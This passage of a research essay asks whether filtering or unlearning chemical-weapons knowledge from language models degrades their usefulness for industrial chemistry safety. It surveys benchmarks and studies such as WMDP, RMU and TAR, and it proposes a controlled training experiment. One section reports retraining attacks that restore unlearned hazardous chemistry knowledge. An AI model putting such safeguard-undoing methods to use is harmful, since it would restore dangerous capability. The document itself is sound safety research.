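Even when a model finds the right document, it may misread it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (2026) tested how accurately four models extracted information from chemical safety data sheets. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was 84 percent accurate, below the 90 percent that the researchers required for unsupervised use. The most serious errors were false positives, in which a model reported information it should not have. The study used only ten documents. Its models are also several generations old,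 so current models should do much better. But none of the four had been made ignorant of the chemicals, and a model that had been might find it harder to notice an implausible number.

An ignorant model would be safer if it admitted its ignorance, but neither filtering nor unlearning teaches it to do so. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), a test of unlearning methods, points out that researchers haven't settled what an unlearned model should do when someone asks about a missing subject. If it behaves like a model that never saw the material, it may make up an answer. If it always replies that it doesn't know, it no longer behaves like such a model, and the reply may reveal what the developer removed. A welder would still clearly be better off with a model that says it doesn't know than with one that makes up an answer.

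Large plants have other safeguards. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging whether a model's advice is fit for use in an industrial plant, states that any real deployment needs a site-specific safety review, trained operators and approval from an accountable person. An engineer at a phosgene plant also has manuals, alarms and colleagues. A model's ignorance is therefore less dangerous there than in a small workshop, where someone using a model on their phone may have nobody else to ask.

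### The accident at Belle

DuPont's chemical plant in Belle, West Virginia, had three accidents within 33 hours on 22 and 23 January 2010. In one of them, a worker died after exposure to phosgene. The Chemical Safety Board, a US federal agency that investigates such accidents, published a draft report in July 2011 and the final version that September.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigation Finds Three DuPont Accidents in Belle West Virginia* (2011), which announced the draft report, blames the accidents on preventable failures, including poor maintenance of a phosgene hose. The board urged DuPont to enclose all the areas where it made or stored phosgene, so that a leak could not spread. The board's *CSB Votes to Approve Final Report on Three Accidents at DuPont Belle* (2011) adds that the company had failed to investigate near misses, and calls on the federal workplace safety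 regulator and industry groups to tighten safeguards for highly toxic gases.

A filter that looked for the word "phosgene" would delete the report and both announcements. The model would lose the account of how phosgene escaped and killed someone, along with the report's material on the other two accidents. Losing the lessons about equipment design, maintenance and near misses would matter more, because they apply to any plant that handles a dangerous substance.

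Deleting one report would make little difference to a large model if it could still learn the same principles from safety textbooks. But the same filter would also remove many of those textbooks, because they illustrate the principles with real accidents and a long book is likely to mention phosgene or hydrogen cyanide somewhere.

Content-based removal should keep the Belle report, but a poorly built classifier might remove it. The July announcement describes phosgene as "a gas used as a chemical weapon in World War I". A classifier that flagged any text containing the words "chemical weapon" would flag a document whose purpose is to prevent another death. Developers could use accident reports like this one as harmless examples when training a classifier, and as test cases afterwards.

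### What chemistry tests measure

The tests of filtered models found little or no loss in general ability, but they barely covered this kind of work. MMLU, the most common check, covers 57 subjects, and only two are chemistry, at school and college level. If every subject counted equally, a drop of 20 points in both would lower the overall score by only 0.7 points, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise.

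Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring MMLU's chemistry and biology questions separately. They found no significant drop, which is reassuring about textbook chemistry, but a model could answer those questions perfectly without knowing how to handle a cyanide spill.

Specialist tests cover much more chemistry, though most of it is for students and researchers. *ChemLLM* (2024) introduced ChemBench, a test with 4,100 multiple-choice questions in nine tasks about molecules and reactions. Adrian Mirza and colleagues gave the same name to a separate, better-known test, which compares models with human chemists and includes some questions on toxicity and safety. *ChemEval* (2024) uses tasks chosen from the viewpoint of chemical researchers. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) tested 40 open models on questions at four levels of difficulty, including some questions that require a numerical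 answer.

*ChemInsight* (2026), the newest of these tests, has a useful design for industrial questions, though it wasn't built for them. It groups 203 questions into 50 bundles and gives two scores, one for the share of all questions a model answers correctly and one reflecting how far it gets through a complex task with several steps. Even recent reasoning models scored low on both. Planning for a leak is a similar task, since a model has to identify the gas, find the exposure limit, consider the wind and decide whom to move. A model that lacked only the first fact could get every later step wrong, and an average over separate questions would partly hide this.

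*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) reports that safety is a larger part of testing in chemistry than in mathematics or physics. Its main example is ChemSafetyBench, which is probably the most likely of these tests to detect a direct loss because its questions cover listed chemicals. It would be less likely to detect an indirect loss, such as a decline in a model's ability to compare plastics additives.

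Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *A large language model system for the field of chemical engineering technology* that existing chemistry tests are of limited use for judging the skills needed at industrial scale, such as choosing equipment and improving a process. They describe ChemEBench, a test with separate levels for basic knowledge, advanced knowledge and professional skill. It is closer to a plant engineer's work than the other tests, but testing a model's usefulness to a fumigation adviser or a cosmetic chemist would still require different questions.

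In the same work, Zhang and colleagues further trained a general model with 70 billion parameters on 19 billion tokens about chemical engineering, then on 2.75 million examples of questions and other tasks. This gives some idea of how much text a model needs to become good at the subject. They added this training because general training text tends to be shallow in any one field. If industrial chemistry is already thinly covered, a filter that removes part of it may do more harm than it would to a subject with plenty of text.

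### What unlearning has done to chemistry

No published study appears to have removed knowledge of any of the six chemicals from a model and then tested the model on industrial chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports unlearning experiments only in biology and cybersecurity. It explains that the researchers weren't sure the safety benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

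Their results in the other two subjects support that caution. Unlearning lowered the score of the model Zephyr-7B on the biology part of WMDP from 65.5 percent to 29.3 percent. The model's overall MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points, and it kept its knowledge of college biology. But its scores fell sharply in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to what the researchers had removed. They concluded that the method had unlearned too much, including introductory material.

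One reason was the text the researchers used to protect the model's other knowledge. They had collected harmless biology and cybersecurity text for this, but general encyclopaedia articles worked better because the specialist text tended to reteach the model the unwanted material. A developer who wanted to remove knowledge of chemical weapons from a model might face the same choice. Text about plastics and pesticides would protect industrial chemistry but could bring back some of that knowledge.

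*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied unlearning to hazardous chemistry, using a private collection of text on the subject and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. It compared several existing methods with a new one, TAR, which simulates attempts to retrain the model and adjusts it to resist them. The table gives scores in percent for TAR and the two existing methods that worked.

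| Method | MMLU without related subjects | WMDP-Chem | WMDP-Chem after retraining attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| LLMU | 67.0 | 30.1 | 44.3 |
| RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |

The table does not show whether RMU damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry. RMU lowered the weapons score almost to the level of guessing and lowered the score for other abilities by only 0.6 points, although retraining brought most of the removed knowledge back. TAR withstood the retraining but lowered the score for other abilities by almost 12 points. That score, in the first column, is meant to measure harmless abilities, but it leaves out the MMLU subjects related to the knowledge being removed, which are the ones the method was most likely to damage.

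Two other methods in the comparison did not lower the WMDP-Chem score even before the attacks, though both lowered the biology score. Chemistry may be harder to unlearn, or the private text may have matched the test less well.

TAR might also make an open model harder for a manufacturer to adapt. The researchers trained the chemistry-protected model further on economics, which raised its economics score by about four points without restoring the hazardous knowledge, but they didn't try further training on industrial chemistry. A method that makes it harder to teach a model about chemical weapons might also make it harder to teach it about polyurethane, and a plastics company would want to know whether it does before choosing such a model.

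More recent work has the same gap. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) covers all three parts of WMDP but measures the damage with MMLU. *ICCU* (2026) also uses MMLU, with the questions from all 57 subjects pooled. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) describes the chemistry part of WMDP but leaves it out of the combined score for forgetting. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) includes hazardous chemistry, but only in multiple-choice form, and cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended questions, which are the kind a firefighter would ask.

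Hu and colleagues looked at questions that mix removed and harmless knowledge. For example, they ask how a model that has unlearned biological weapons should handle a question about Botox for migraines, since Botox is a medicine made from a toxin that could also be a weapon. Questions about phosgene in a workshop mix the two kinds of knowledge in the same way.

To test such cases on a large scale, they joined a harmless question to one from the unlearned subject and measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question the unlearned model still gave. With all five methods they tried on WMDP, the score was at least two thirds lower for the joined questions than for the harmless question alone. They didn't report how the original model did on this comparison, so some of the drop may come from asking two things at once. The models had unlearned biology and cybersecurity text,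 not chemistry.

A second test from the same study is easier to interpret. Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in MMLU questions with a term from the unlearned subject, leaving the right answer unchanged. The change did little harm to accuracy for most unlearning methods, but the RMU model's accuracy fell from about 61 to 50 percent. A model treated with RMU might get a question about foam wrong because the word "phosgene" appeared in it.

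### Evidence of indirect loss from filtering

The clearest evidence of indirect loss comes from a small experiment by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025). In *Beyond Data Filtering*, they trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia articles. For one model, they removed every article that an automatic classifier had labelled as biology, 3.7 percent of the text, but kept the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

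The filtered model became worse at predicting text about those three neighbouring subjects, even though it was trained on the same articles about them. Apparently, some of what was in the biology articles was also useful for those subjects. The model got slightly better at culture, geography and history because more of its training was on them. A test of general knowledge would have shown an improvement despite the decline in the neighbouring subjects.

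Shilov and colleagues averaged their results for the three neighbouring subjects, so the loss in chemistry alone is unknown. Their model was tiny by current standards, and they measured how well it predicted text, not how well it answered questions. But the direction of the result agrees with what Glarou and Jaggi found when they filtered out medicine, and it gives a good reason to test related subjects separately.

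A stricter version of the filter also removed the neighbouring articles. The resulting model retained less biology but did considerably worse on the neighbouring topics. List-based removal resembles this stricter filter because it deletes the surrounding industrial text along with anything about weapons.

The study's main proposal is a method that might reduce the damage by steering what the model learns from biology text into a small set of parameters, which the developer can switch off after training. On the neighbouring subjects, the resulting model did better than the strictly filtered one but worse than the one that lost only biology articles, and it retained less biology knowledge than either. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 5 or 6 percent. A developer could also get the two models that O'Brien suggested from a single training run, by keeping one version with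 the parameters on and one with them off.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could measure the loss directly by training several models of the same design on the same number of tokens and varying only the filter.

| Model | What the filter removes | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Nothing | The starting point |
| List-based | Every document that names one of the six | The total loss from a list |
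| List-based, passages only | Only the passages about the six | How much of that loss is direct |
| Content-based | Documents about making or using weapons | The loss from a targeted filter |
| Random | As many tokens as the list removes, chosen at random | The loss from having less varied text |

The random model is needed as a comparison because any large deletion might do some harm. If it did as badly as the list-based model, the names on the list would not be the cause of the harm. The content-based filter would remove far less text, so it would need its own comparison with a smaller random deletion. It would also be worth deleting an equal amount of chemistry text that names none of the six chemicals, to test whether these six matter more than others.

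Comparing the passages-only model with the other two would separate the direct loss from the indirect loss. If the unfiltered model scored 70 percent on industrial tasks, the passages-only model 62 percent and the list-based model 55 percent, the direct loss would be about 8 points and the indirect loss about 7. The split would be approximate, because a classifier would miss some passages about the six chemicals and remove some that are mainly about something else.

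An experiment can measure how much chemistry a model loses to filtering only if the model would be good at chemistry without it. When Rathi and Radford first trained models on ordinary web text for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, even those with 1.8 billion parameters did badly on the relevant medical tests, so they switched to a more educational collection. A chemistry experiment would need similar text, with plenty of patents, safety data sheets and trade literature, and preferably a larger model.

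Most of the new work would be writing the test. Plant engineers, mine metallurgists, growers' advisers, firefighters and cosmetic chemists could supply questions from their own jobs, and other specialists could check that none would help anyone make or use a weapon. Some questions should name the chemical, some should cover other facts from the deleted documents, and some should describe a situation, such as the welder's, where the model has to warn of the hazard without being asked. When the model gets a question wrong, graders should record whether it admitted ignorance or gave false reassurance, because false reassurance is much more dangerous.

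The test would have to be fairly large. If two models each answer 1,000 separate questions and score around 60 percent, chance could easily produce a gap of about 4 points. With 100 questions each, the gap could be about 14 points, so a short test for each chemical would detect only severe damage. Giving both models the same questions would narrow these margins. Researchers should also train more than one copy of each model, as Shilov and colleagues did when they averaged three runs.

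Each model should take the test without documents, with the right safety sheet, and with a search tool. Testing with the sheet would show whether the model can still interpret a document about an unfamiliar chemical, and testing with search would show whether it searches for one when it needs to. If search eliminated the gap on direct questions but not on the hidden hazards, developers of online models would still have a reason to keep the safety text.

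The researchers would also have to measure how much weapons knowledge each model had lost, using WMDP-Chem and more practical tests under secure conditions. The case for removing everything on the lists would be much stronger if the list-based model lost no more industrial skill than the random one and retained clearly less weapons knowledge than the content-based one. If it lost many points on industrial tasks but hardly any extra weapons knowledge, there would be little reason to use the lists this way.

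A pilot could start with unlearning, which takes much less computing than training from scratch. Hu and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics processors. With similar equipment, a university group could apply RMU to an open model, using text about chemical weapons, and then ask it about foam, fumigants and cyanide waste. This would provide the chemistry scores missing from the published tables, though it wouldn't show what a training filter does.
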